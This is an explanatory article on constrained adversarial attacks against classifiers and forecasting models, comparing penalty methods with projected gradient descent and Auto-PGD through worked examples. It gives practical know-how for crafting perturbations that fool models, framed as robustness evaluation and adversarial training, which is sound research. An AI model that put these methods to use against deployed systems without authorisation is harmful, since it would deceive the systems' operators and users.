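# Constrained adversarial attacks: enforcing hard constraints and using penalties

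## What problem does a constrained adversarial attack solve?

In an adversarial attack on a machine-learning model, the attacker looks for a small change to the model's input that produces a chosen outcome, such as a wrong label on a photograph or a shifted forecast of a share price. This change is called the perturbation, or sometimes input noise, and is written δ. Adding it to an input x gives the adversarial example x + δ. The attack is constrained because the perturbation must stay small, the outcome must reach a set threshold, or both. Finding δ is therefore a constrained optimisation problem, in which the goal is to find the best point among those that satisfy stated conditions.

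Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists demonstrations against spam filters from 2004. Research on them grew into a large field after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term and found such examples for deep image classifiers. They made barely visible changes to photographs that the network AlexNet had classified correctly, and AlexNet then labelled them as ostriches. Random noise is far less effective. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 (where pixel values run from 0 to 1) made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got about half of them right. Perturbations found by optimisation, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero.

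The gradient with respect to the input makes the search practical. When engineers train a neural network, they differentiate a loss, a number that is large when the model is wrong, with respect to the model's weights, and then change the weights to lower the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and differentiates the same loss with respect to the input. This gives one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for derivatives in a network, can compute either gradient.

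Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why tiny steps along this gradient can have large effects. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n features whose weights have average magnitude m. Moving every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. With 1,000 features and an average weight magnitude of 0.5, moving each feature by only 0.01 raises the score by 5. In their test of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, changing each pixel by 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

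Computing this gradient exactly requires access to the model's internals. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. A black-box attacker can estimate gradients from the scores the model returns, or build the adversarial example on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target. Black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider can do. Researchers use white-box attacks mainly to learn how a model performs in the worst case, and most optimisation methods for constrained attacks assume white-box access.

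### Measuring the perturbation

"Small" needs a number, and the usual choice is a norm, a measure of a vector's length. Take δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0).

- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values: 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value: 0.4.

The noise limit, ε, is the maximum size of the noise δ, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure it. An ℓ∞ limit lets every pixel change a little, while an ℓ1 limit tends to favour larger changes to a few pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but acknowledged that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. The attack must also satisfy the box constraint, which keeps every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1 so that the result is a valid image. An 8-bit image file further restricts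 each pixel to 256 levels. Carlini and Wagner ignored this restriction during the search and rounded the result at the end. Where rounding broke the attack, they adjusted the image one pixel at a time to restore it.

### Two standard problems

Researchers pose the attack in two ways. In the first they fix the noise limit and look for the worst outcome, where L is the loss and y the correct label:

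maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In the second they fix the outcome and look for the smallest noise:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the model giving x + δ a label other than y.

The box constraint applies to both forms. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) calls them max-loss and min-radius, and *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) calls the corresponding attacks FixedBudget and MinNorm. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, as in the ostrich example.

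A solution to the second problem settles the first for every ε, at least on the question of whether an attack can succeed. Write r(x) for the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the label of x. If ε is below r(x), no allowed perturbation works. If ε is r(x) or more, at least one does. So robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under attack, follows directly, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write it:

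robust accuracy at ε = share of test inputs with r(x) > ε.

Suppose five images have r = 0, 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.0, where the model misclassifies the first without any added noise. These five solutions give a robust accuracy of 80% at ε = 0, 60% at ε = 0.5 and 40% at ε = 1. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes the smallest-noise problem as the more general and more difficult one. Solving it does not show how high the loss could go within a given limit.

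One can also search for the smallest adversarial perturbation by running fixed-limit attacks and adjusting the limit, ε. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) turns this into an algorithm that minimises ε by alternating between updating it and improving the perturbation δ within the current limit.

For deep networks, practical solvers rarely find r(x) exactly. They return a perturbation that works and whose length is at least r(x), so a weak solver makes a model look more robust than it is. The error can be large. For a small digit-recognition network, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports an average perturbation, relative to the size of the image, of 0.2 with its own method and 1.0 with the one-step fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

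### Why researchers solve them

The first reason is to measure robustness. Public benchmarks mostly report robust accuracy at one agreed ε. This makes models easy to compare but can mislead, because one model may be ahead at a small limit and behind at a larger one. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from the benchmark's reference value, 17 defended models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, shifted by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. Liang and colleagues looked for a rigorous justification of the customary ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 and found none. They prefer r(x) because it also identifies the fragile inputs.

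The second reason is to train against the worst case, and here the fixed-limit form is the natural one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task as a minimisation wrapped around an attack, with θ for the model's weights:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y).

The attack carries out the inner maximization, and the outer minimization trains the network on what the attack finds. If the inner search stops well short of the maximum, the weight update can point the wrong way. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that the search usually gets close to the maximum, though it does not exclude a rare, much worse perturbation that gradient methods miss. Their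 trained networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. NIST counts adversarial training among the three classes of defence that have proved resilient, though it usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs.

### From a changed label to an inequality

"The label must change" is an awkward condition for a gradient method. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest, and a tiny change in the input usually leaves that pick as it was. The label is flat almost everywhere and then jumps, so its gradient is no guide. The scores themselves vary smoothly enough to be useful, and the condition becomes

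(score of the correct class) − (highest score among the others) < 0.

If the scores are 3.1 for "cat", 2.4 for "dog" and −0.5 for "ship", and the image shows a cat, the left-hand side is 0.7. The attacker can now measure the remaining gap and find which pixel changes reduce it. For a targeted attack, Carlini and Wagner likewise replaced "the label equals t" with f(x + δ) ≤ 0 for a suitable function f. They tried seven such functions, and the quality of the resulting attacks differed by a factor of three.

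The plain gap between scores depends on their scale. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 changes no label but makes the gap 1,000 times larger, and extreme scaling can leave the attacker without usable gradients. Rony and colleagues therefore divide the gap by the distance between the highest and third-highest scores, which cancels the scaling.

### When the outcome is an expected value

When the attacker's desired outcome is an inequality on a number, that number can come from a model other than a classifier. In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) attacked models that predict share prices and electricity consumption. At each time step, such a model outputs a probability distribution, draws a value from it, and feeds that value back in to produce the distribution for the next step, so its output y is a random sequence.

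The attacker picks a statistic χ, which maps each possible sequence y to one number, and targets its average over all sequences, E[χ(y)]. If χ(y) is the price on day ten, E[χ(y)] is the expected price on day ten. If χ(y) is 1 when that price exceeds 110 and 0 otherwise, E[χ(y)] is the probability of exceeding 110. The smallest-noise problem is then to minimise ‖δ‖ subject to E[χ(y)] ≥ target, where the distribution of y depends on x + δ.

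This expectation generally has no formula, because each draw changes every later distribution. The attacker can only estimate it by running the model many times and averaging the results. The attacker also needs the gradient of that average, which requires special estimators.

### Feasible points, hard constraints and soft ones

A point is feasible if it satisfies every constraint, up to a stated numerical tolerance. The tolerance matters because computed solutions rarely land exactly on a boundary. Liang and colleagues, for instance, ran their solver with a tolerance of 0.01 on constraint violation. A solution must satisfy a hard constraint, even if doing so worsens the objective. It may violate a soft constraint, but the objective then includes a penalty for the violation.

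Whoever poses the problem decides whether a requirement is a hard constraint or a quantity to minimise. Dang-Nhu and colleagues first required the output to equal a target, then relaxed this to minimising the distance between the output's expected value and the target. They kept the noise limit as a hard constraint. An attacker who must push a forecast past a trading threshold, but only prefers the noise to be small, would instead make the threshold the hard constraint and minimise the noise.

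Algorithms handle a constraint in three main ways:

- penalise: add to the objective a term that grows with the violation;
- project: replace an infeasible point by the nearest feasible one;
- adjust a multiplier: put a weight on the constraint, and let the algorithm raise it while the constraint fails and lower it when there is slack.

### A linear example with an exact answer

A problem small enough to solve by hand makes these methods easy to compare. The input has two features, and the model's score after the perturbation is

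s(x + δ) = 10 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂.

The attacker must bring the score to zero or below while minimising ½‖δ‖², where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 norm. Squaring and halving the norm does not change which δ is optimal, and it makes the gradient of the objective equal to δ.

The weights (3, 4) form a vector of length 5, so a perturbation of length ℓ can lower the score by at most 5ℓ, and only by pointing exactly opposite to the weights. Lowering it by 10 takes a length of at least 2. The solution is therefore 2 × (−0.6, −0.8):

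δ = (−1.2, −1.6), with ‖δ‖ = 2 and ½‖δ‖² = 2.

As a check, 10 − 3.6 − 6.4 = 0. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the general formula for a linear score as minus the current score times the weight vector, divided by the vector's squared length. Here that is −10 × (3, 4) / 25, which gives the same point.

In the fixed-limit problem, the lowest reachable score with noise limit ε is 10 − 5ε. At ε = 1.5 that is 2.5 and the attack fails, at ε = 2 it just succeeds, and at ε = 3 the score can go down to −5. The choice of norm changes both the direction and the size of the best perturbation. Under ℓ∞, the attacker changes each feature by about −1.43. Under ℓ1, the best perturbation leaves the first feature alone and changes the second, which has the larger weight, by −2.5.

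The exact solution lies on the boundary, where the score is 0, so a classifier that switches labels only below 0 keeps the original label. To overcome this problem in practice, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthened their final perturbations by 2%, which here would bring the score to −0.2. For a deep network, they apply the linear formula repeatedly, each time to a new linear approximation at the current point, until the label changes. The resulting perturbations are small but not guaranteed to be the smallest.

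## Why does a penalty term meet a constraint only approximately?

Adding a penalty term to the objective turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one, which an ordinary optimiser can minimise. Researchers use the word "penalty" for three different terms, however, and only some of them miss the constraint. For a constraint s ≤ 0 and a weight c > 0 that the user chooses, the quantity to minimise is one of these:

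- fixed weighted sum: objective + c·s;
- squared penalty: objective + ½c·max(0, s)²;
- hinge penalty: objective + c·max(0, s).

The squared and hinge penalties are zero while the constraint holds and grow with the violation. The weighted sum keeps falling as s drops below zero. Changing the constraint from s ≤ 0 to s ≤ −5 would change the sum by a constant without moving its minimum.

### The three penalties on the linear example

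In the linear example, the score is s = 10 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, the objective is ½‖δ‖², and the exact solution is a perturbation of length 2.

For the weighted sum, setting the gradient δ + c(3, 4) to zero gives δ = −c(3, 4) and a score of 10 − 25c. The score is zero only at c = 0.4. At c = 0.1 the score is 7.5 and the attack fails. At c = 1 the score is −15 and the noise has length 5, which is 2.5 times the length needed.

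The value 0.4 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best objective would fall if the attacker accepted a slightly higher score. In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove that if the objective and the constraint are convex and some regularity conditions hold, a weight equal to the multiplier makes the constrained solution a minimiser of the weighted sum. (A function is convex if a straight line between two points of its graph never runs below the graph.) But nobody knows the multiplier before solving the problem.

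For the squared penalty, the gradient is δ + c·s·(3, 4) as long as s is positive. Setting it to zero gives

s = 10 / (1 + 25c).

The leftover score is 2.86 when the penalty weight c is 0.1, 0.385 when c is 1, and 0.040 when c is 10. It shrinks as c grows but never reaches zero.

The hinge gives the same answer as the weighted sum up to c = 0.4. For any larger c, its minimum stays at the exact solution. The table lists the score at each minimum, with the length of the noise in brackets.

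| Weight c | Weighted sum | Squared penalty | Hinge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5 (0.5) | 2.86 (1.43) | 7.5 (0.5) |
| 0.4 | 0 (2) | 0.909 (1.82) | 0 (2) |
| 1 | −15 (5) | 0.385 (1.92) | 0 (2) |
| 10 | −240 (50) | 0.040 (1.99) | 0 (2) |

Shortening the noise by a small amount h from the exact solution lowers the objective by about 2h and raises the score from 0 to 5h. The squared penalty adds 12.5ch², which for any c is less than 2h when h is small enough, so a small enough violation always lowers the total. The hinge adds 5ch, which offsets the decrease in the objective once c is at least 0.4. *The Unified Separation Condition* (Abbasov, 2026) gives the same explanation for the general case: the squared penalty has zero slope at the boundary, while the hinge keeps a positive slope right up to it.

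Penalties are therefore not always soft. Optimisation theorists call a penalty exact if some finite weight makes the constrained solution a minimiser of the penalised objective. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that, for convex problems, the hinge is exact at any weight above the multiplier. Kanzow and Weiß (2025), in *A Modified Exact Penalty Approach for General Constrained ℓ0-Sparse Optimization Problems*, restate a theorem by Clarke that does not need convexity. In that theorem, the penalty is the distance to the feasible set, and its weight must be at least the steepest rate at which the objective can change. In the linear example, that rate is 2 at the solution and the hinge equals 5c times the distance, so 5c ≥ 2, which again gives c ≥ 0.4.

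Exactness also depends on how the user writes the constraint. Abbasov's condition requires that, just outside the feasible set, the violation can always be reduced at a rate bounded away from zero. The constraint max(0, s)² ≤ 0 allows the same perturbations as s ≤ 0 but fails this condition. A hinge penalty on it equals a squared penalty on s ≤ 0.

### The price of a large weight

If the leftover score shrinks as c grows, one remedy is to make c very large. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure for equality constraints: minimise with a moderate weight, then repeatedly raise the weight and minimise again from the last solution. If each round finds the global minimum and the weight grows without bound, every limit point of these solutions solves the constrained problem. But finding the global minimum each time is very hard in practice for non-convex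 functions.

A large weight also makes each round harder. In the linear example, the squared-penalty objective has curvature 1 along the direction that leaves the score unchanged, and curvature 1 + 25c along the direction (3, 4). The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, which here is 1 + 25c. When it is large, the problem is badly conditioned, and the objective's graph is a long, narrow valley. The leftover score is exactly 10 divided by the condition number, so reducing this violation by a factor of ten requires a condition number ten times larger.

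Gradient descent slows down as c grows, because its step size must stay below 2/(1 + 25c) to keep the iterates from bouncing between the valley's walls with growing swings. With steps that small, an error along the valley floor takes about 9 steps to halve at c = 1, 87 steps at c = 10 and 8,700 steps at c = 1,000. The same happens in high dimensions, because a few constraints steepen only a few of the many directions. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Constrained Nuclear Density Functional Theory* (2010) describes the same trade-off in nuclear physics, where the squared penalty forces a compromise between satisfying the constraints and keeping the problem well conditioned.

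The hinge does not need an unbounded weight, but its kink makes the iterates keep hopping across the boundary when the step size is fixed. With c = 1 and a step size of 0.01, a gradient step from just outside the boundary lowers the score by 0.15, and a step from just inside raises it by 0.10. At c = 10, the step from outside lowers the score by 2.4. Shrinking the step size over time reduces the hopping, as do solvers designed for functions with kinks, such as those that Kanzow and Weiß use on problems that include adversarial attacks.

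### When no fixed weight works

In the linear example, the weighted sum at least has one correct weight. Ramirez and colleagues analyse a problem where it has none, which they take from blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova. In one variable, with the limit set to 0.5, the problem is:

minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, for x between 0 and π/2.

Since cos x falls and sin x rises over this range, the answer is the largest feasible x, π/6, where cos x is 0.866. The weighted sum cos x + c·sin x has a negative second derivative throughout the interval, so its minimum must be at one of the ends. Its value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Every weight below 1 therefore gives x = π/2, which violates the constraint, and every weight above 1 gives x = 0, which is feasible but has the worst possible objective. At c = 1, both ends are minima.

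Knowing the multiplier, 0.577, does not help here. With that weight, the derivative of the weighted sum is zero at x = π/6, but that point is a maximum rather than a minimum. The sum is 1.155 there, compared with 1 at x = 0 and 0.577 at x = π/2.

The general reason is the shape of the trade-off curve, which plots the lowest attainable objective (vertical axis) against the value of the constraint function (horizontal axis). Minimising the weighted sum amounts to lowering a straight line of slope −c as far as it can go while still touching the curve. A fixed weight can therefore reach a point only if a line of that slope touches the curve there and no part of the curve lies below the line. In the linear example, the lowest objective for a given score s is (10 − s)²/50. Each slope occurs at only one point on this convex curve, and the slope at s = 0 is −0.4, so only c = 0.4 gives a score of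 exactly 0. In the cosine example, the curve is a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, so the line always last touches it at one of its two ends, and no weight reaches the points in between.

The hinge does better on this problem: cos x + c·max(0, sin x − 0.5) is lowest exactly at π/6 once c exceeds 1.73, while the squared penalty with c = 10 is lowest where sin x is about 0.57. However, π/2 remains a local minimum under both, because sin x is almost flat there, so increasing x toward π/2 lowers the cosine and adds almost no penalty. With the hinge at c = 2, gradient descent from any start above about 1.11 ends at π/2, well outside the limit, so a local search can miss the correct minimum even when the penalty is exact.

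### How hard is it to find the weight?

Even when a good penalty weight exists, finding it takes work, and Ramirez and colleagues ran two experiments to measure how much. In one, they trained a small network on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and required that at most 50% of the network's weights stay active. They added the active share to the loss, multiplied by a fixed penalty weight c, and searched for c by bisection, accepting any result within one percentage point of the target. The two ends of the search range, c = 0.001 and c = 1, left 84.5% and 25.3% of the network's weights active. The next five runs gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and 50.5%, the last at c = 0.221.

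That makes seven full training runs for one network. Each run took about eight minutes, so the search takes almost an hour, and the network it accepts is still half a point over the limit. A method that adjusts the penalty weight during training can reach the target in a single run and adds under 2% to that run's time. Accuracy did not visibly suffer in the search, as all seven networks classified at least 99.96% of the training images correctly, including the one with only a quarter of its weights active.

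The other task was to train a linear classifier on 400 points in the plane while keeping the average predicted probability of class 0 at or above 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty weights between 0 and 100. The 14 smallest left the average between 50% and 54%. The next, c = 2.15, raised it to 75% and reduced accuracy to 74%. The remaining five raised it to 89% or more, with accuracy near 50%. A solution with an average of 70% and an accuracy of 84% exists, and a multiplier method found it for 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid.

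This result is about tuning and does not prove that a fixed weight must fail here. The multiplier settled at 1.83, between the grid points 1 and 2.15, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid might well contain a weight that works. The sweep does show that the useful range is narrow, because increasing the weight by roughly a factor of two takes the penalty from almost no effect to far too much.

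Their argument is also directed only at the fixed weighted sum, not at classical penalty methods, which penalise only the violation and raise the weight in stages. They accept that a penalty is the more natural choice for a preference with no clear threshold, and that a moderately tuned weight often gives an acceptable result. They concede that the updates in constrained methods can oscillate and may need damping. A constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data, although a penalty offers no better protection. This concern matters less for an attack on a single input, because the attacker can test the finished perturbation on that input.

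### Penalty attacks on image classifiers

The early attacks on deep networks used penalties. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the smallest-noise problem with

minimise c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, target label),

while their solver, L-BFGS, kept the pixels within range. This is a fixed weighted sum with the weight on the noise, so here a smaller c gives a stronger attack. They ran the minimisation for a series of weights to find a suitable one. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out themselves that the method would be exact if the loss were convex, and that for neural networks it gives only an approximation. The loss also has no threshold built in. It keeps falling after the label has changed, so the minimum may include noise that only makes the model more confident in the wrong label.

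Carlini and Wagner turned to a hinge. In their most effective formulation, f is the gap between the highest score among the other classes and the score of the target class, cut off at zero:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c·max(0, highest other score − target score).

The second term is zero once the model picks the target class. An attacker who wants a safety margin can lower the cut-off from zero to −κ, so that the term keeps falling until the target class's score is κ above the next highest.

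Carlini and Wagner found that the size of c affected their results even when it was large, although any sufficiently large c should work if the hinge is exact. They ran their attack on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100. It rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when c was above 1, but above 1 the perturbations grew longer as c rose. They explain that when c is large, the first steps of gradient descent go almost entirely in the direction that lowers f fastest and take little account of the perturbation's length, so the descent ends at a poor local solution.

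They therefore look for the smallest c that makes the attack succeed. The perturbation from this c was within 5% of the best they found with any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases. To compare their formulations, they used binary search to try 20 values of c per attack, with 10,000 gradient steps for each value, or 200,000 steps per attack.

The same experiments show how the choice of constraint function affects the weight. Of the seven functions tested, the one built on cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, did worst. Along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's score rises almost linearly, but its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at first and then steep. For the cross-entropy version, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and about 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so a weight large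 enough to start the search is some 500,000 times too large at the end. This is a milder form of the bulging trade-off curve, and using scores instead of probabilities largely straightens it.

No single weight suits all images either. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports the best weight, c, that the Carlini–Wagner attack found for each MNIST image. These weights ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, and adversarially trained networks often needed higher values. The attack tried nine values of c, with up to 10,000 steps for each, and computed about 54,000 gradients on MNIST. On 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, it ran for more than 35 hours on one graphics card.

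They then limited the attack to 100 steps and tuned its settings on each dataset for this limit. They used the steps either on one fixed weight or on a search over four weights with 25 steps each. The noise columns give the mean ℓ2 length of the noise in successful untargeted attacks. The last column gives the success rate on MNIST when the attack must produce the hardest target label for each image.

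| Weights × steps | Noise, MNIST | Noise, ImageNet | Success, hardest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10,000 | 1.40 | 0.47 | 100% |
| 4 × 25 | 1.74 | 1.58 | 69.9% |
| 1 × 100 | 1.59 | 0.99 | 31.7% |

Searching over penalty weights raises the success rate for difficult targets, but leaves too few steps per weight to make the noise small. Using a single weight gives smaller noise on images where the attack succeeds, but the attack fails on many others.

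### Keeping only the perturbations that work

A defender of penalties can reply that none of this invalidates an attack. The program can check every iterate, discard those that leave the label unchanged, and return the smallest of the rest. Many attacks do this, including the augmented Lagrangian attack that Rony and colleagues proposed in 2020. The reply is correct as far as it goes. A perturbation that changes the label is a real adversarial example however the search found it, and for an ordinary classifier one run of the model settles the matter. (If the outcome is an expected value, the check itself is an estimate from samples.)

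The filter can work even in the cosine example. With c = 0.3 and a start at x = 0.4, gradient descent on the weighted sum moves towards π/2 and passes π/6 on the way, so with small steps the last feasible iterate is nearly optimal. From x = 1, it also moves towards π/2 but never reaches a feasible point. An attack usually starts at an infeasible point too, because the model classifies the unaltered input correctly, which violates the outcome constraint.

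But a valid perturbation may still be longer than necessary. On ImageNet, the full Carlini–Wagner search succeeded on every image with a mean perturbation length of 0.47. An attack by Rony and colleagues that projects the perturbation onto a chosen length instead of penalising it also succeeded on every image, with a mean of 0.36 after 1,000 steps. Measuring robustness with the Carlini–Wagner penalty attack alone would have overestimated the average distance to the nearest error by about 30%.

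The search may also fail to find an adversarial example, and an evaluation then counts the input as robust. In the test with the hardest labels on MNIST, the attack with a single weight failed on 68% of the images, although the longer search succeeded on all of them. Raising the weight does not always remove the violation. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* explains that, with the squared penalty, the iterates can converge to a point where the violation has stopped falling but is still above zero.

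With the squared penalty, a search can fail to find a feasible point even on the linear example. If gradient descent starts at δ = 0 and takes small steps, the score falls steadily from 10 towards 10/(1 + 25c) and never reaches zero, so no iterate is feasible. The attacker can correct this by aiming below the limit, penalising max(0, s + m)² with a margin m. The margin that brings the score exactly to zero is 0.4/c, the Lagrange multiplier divided by the penalty weight. The attacker does not know the multiplier, but augmented Lagrangian methods estimate it as they run.

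## When can the noise limit be enforced at every step?

A program can keep a perturbation within the noise limit at every step if it has a cheap way to compute the nearest allowed point. For the common norms this takes a line or two of code, and the fixed-limit problem then needs no penalty weight. The standard method of this kind is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls arguably the most widely used attack among those that rely on gradients. It works as follows:

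1. Start at δ = 0 or at a random perturbation within the limit.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, at x + δ.
3. Take a step of size α uphill: add α·sign(g) to δ under an ℓ∞ limit, or α·g/‖g‖ under an ℓ2 limit.
4. Project: replace δ by the nearest perturbation that satisfies the noise limit and the pixel range.
5. Go back to line 2 until the iterations run out.

The method is called "descent" because textbooks state it for minimisation; an attacker who wants a high loss minimises its negative. In line 3, sign(g) is +1 for a pixel if brightening it raises the loss and −1 if darkening it does. If the loss were linear, this step would raise it as much as any step that changes each pixel by at most α. Mądry and colleagues point out that a single step of size ε from the original image is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. They also found that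 the loss levels off after a few iterations, and that different random starts reach similar losses with perturbations that are far apart.

### The projection formulas

Each constraint on its own has a simple projection:

- ℓ∞ limit: clip every component δᵢ to the interval from −ε to ε.
- ℓ2 limit: if ‖δ‖ is greater than ε, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖; otherwise leave it alone.
- Pixel range: clip every δᵢ to the interval from −xᵢ to 1 − xᵢ.

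Line 4 of PGD must find the nearest point that satisfies both the noise limit and the pixel range. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each constraint restricts δᵢ to an interval, so the program can clip δᵢ to the overlap, from max(−ε, −xᵢ) to min(ε, 1 − xᵢ). Clipping to one interval and then the other, in either order, gives the same result.

Under an ℓ2 limit, the order in which the noise limit and the pixel range are enforced matters, and neither order is exact in general. Suppose an image has two pixels, x = (0.4, 0), with ε = 1, and a gradient step gives δ = (1.2, 0.9). Since pixel values can't exceed 1, δ₁ can be at most 0.6.

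| Method | Result | Distance from (1.2, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit first, then pixel range | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.67 |
| Pixel range first, then limit | (0.55, 0.83) | 0.65 |
| Nearest allowed point | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.61 |

All three results satisfy both the noise limit and the pixel range. Clipping and scaling both move the perturbation's components towards zero, so clipping cannot lengthen a perturbation that already satisfies the limit, and scaling cannot push a pixel out of range. Liang and colleagues prove this for any image, and they observed that clipping before scaling comes much closer to the exact projection than the reverse order. For ℓ1 limits, using these two steps in place of the exact projection weakens attacks, and they credit later work with an exact formula for that case.

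The exact ℓ2 projection also takes little computation. The program multiplies the perturbation by a common factor, clips it to the pixel range, and adjusts the factor until the clipped perturbation has length ε. In the example the factor is 8/9, which gives (1.07, 0.8) before clipping and (0.6, 0.8) after it.

### The linear example with a noise limit of 1

In the linear example, the score is 10 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, and the attacker wants it at zero or below. The noise limit is ε = 1 in the ℓ2 norm, the step size is 0.5, and there is no pixel range. The attacker moves in the direction opposite the weights (3, 4), so each step adds (−0.3, −0.4).

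After two steps, δ is (−0.6, −0.8), its length is 1 and the score is 5. The third step leads to (−0.9, −1.2), which has length 1.5. Projection divides this by 1.5 and returns (−0.6, −0.8). Every later step ends at the same point, so the search has converged to the best perturbation within the limit, and the attack has failed.

Projection makes the noise limit a hard constraint, while lowering the score remains the objective. PGD lowers the score as far as the limit allows, which may not be enough to change the label. The limit can also be larger than necessary. With ε = 3, PGD uses noise of length 3 and reaches a score of −5, although a length just over 2 would change the label. An attacker who wants the smallest noise therefore has to adjust the limit as well.

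### Auto-PGD and the choice of step size

PGD has no penalty weight, but it has a step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify three weaknesses of the usual fixed step size: it does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems, it does not account for how many iterations remain, and it does not adjust when progress stalls.

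Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed set, and halves it when the search stops improving. With 100 iterations, it checks progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a checkpoint in either of two cases:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

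After halving the step size, the search resumes from the best perturbation found so far. Each update also uses momentum by adding 75% of the new projected step to 25% of the previous move, then projecting the result again. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ noise. They repeated the test with three losses: cross-entropy, the gap between scores, and that gap corrected for the scale of the scores. The table gives the average robust accuracy, in per cent, for Auto-PGD and the PGD version that was most often strongest. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

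| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84 | 54.00 |
| Score gap | 50.42 | 49.46 |
| Scaled score gap | 50.47 | 48.53 |

The better step-size rule improves the attack by one or two points, and replacing cross-entropy improves it by four or five. Replacing cross-entropy helps partly because a very confident model has a cross-entropy gradient so close to zero that the computer rounds it to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD never changes the affected pixels. On one CIFAR-10 model, almost every entry of the gradient was rounded to zero, and PGD became effective only after Croce and Hein divided the model's scores by a constant.

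All of these attacks satisfied the noise limit, but that doesn't show that they reached the highest possible loss, and PGD has no built-in test for this. Liang and colleagues ran Auto-PGD for 500 iterations on CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 on larger photographs. The iteration with the highest loss varied from image to image and often came after the default stopping point of 100.

### Changing variables so that every value is valid

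An alternative to correcting invalid values is to write the input as a function that cannot produce them. Carlini and Wagner did this for the pixel range. They set each pixel of the adversarial image to

½(tanh(w) + 1)

and searched over w instead of the pixel. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, lies strictly between −1 and 1, so any real w gives a pixel between 0 and 1. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 2 gives 0.982. The search over w has no constraints, so an ordinary optimiser can carry it out.

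A change of variables can also enforce a noise limit. Setting δᵢ = ε·tanh(wᵢ) enforces an ℓ∞ limit, and δ = ε·w/√(1 + ‖w‖²) enforces an ℓ2 limit. But the best perturbation usually lies on the boundary, which these functions reach only as w goes to infinity. In the linear example with ε = 1, a w of length 3 in the best direction gives a score of 5.26, and one of length 10 gives 5.02. PGD reached exactly 5 in two steps.

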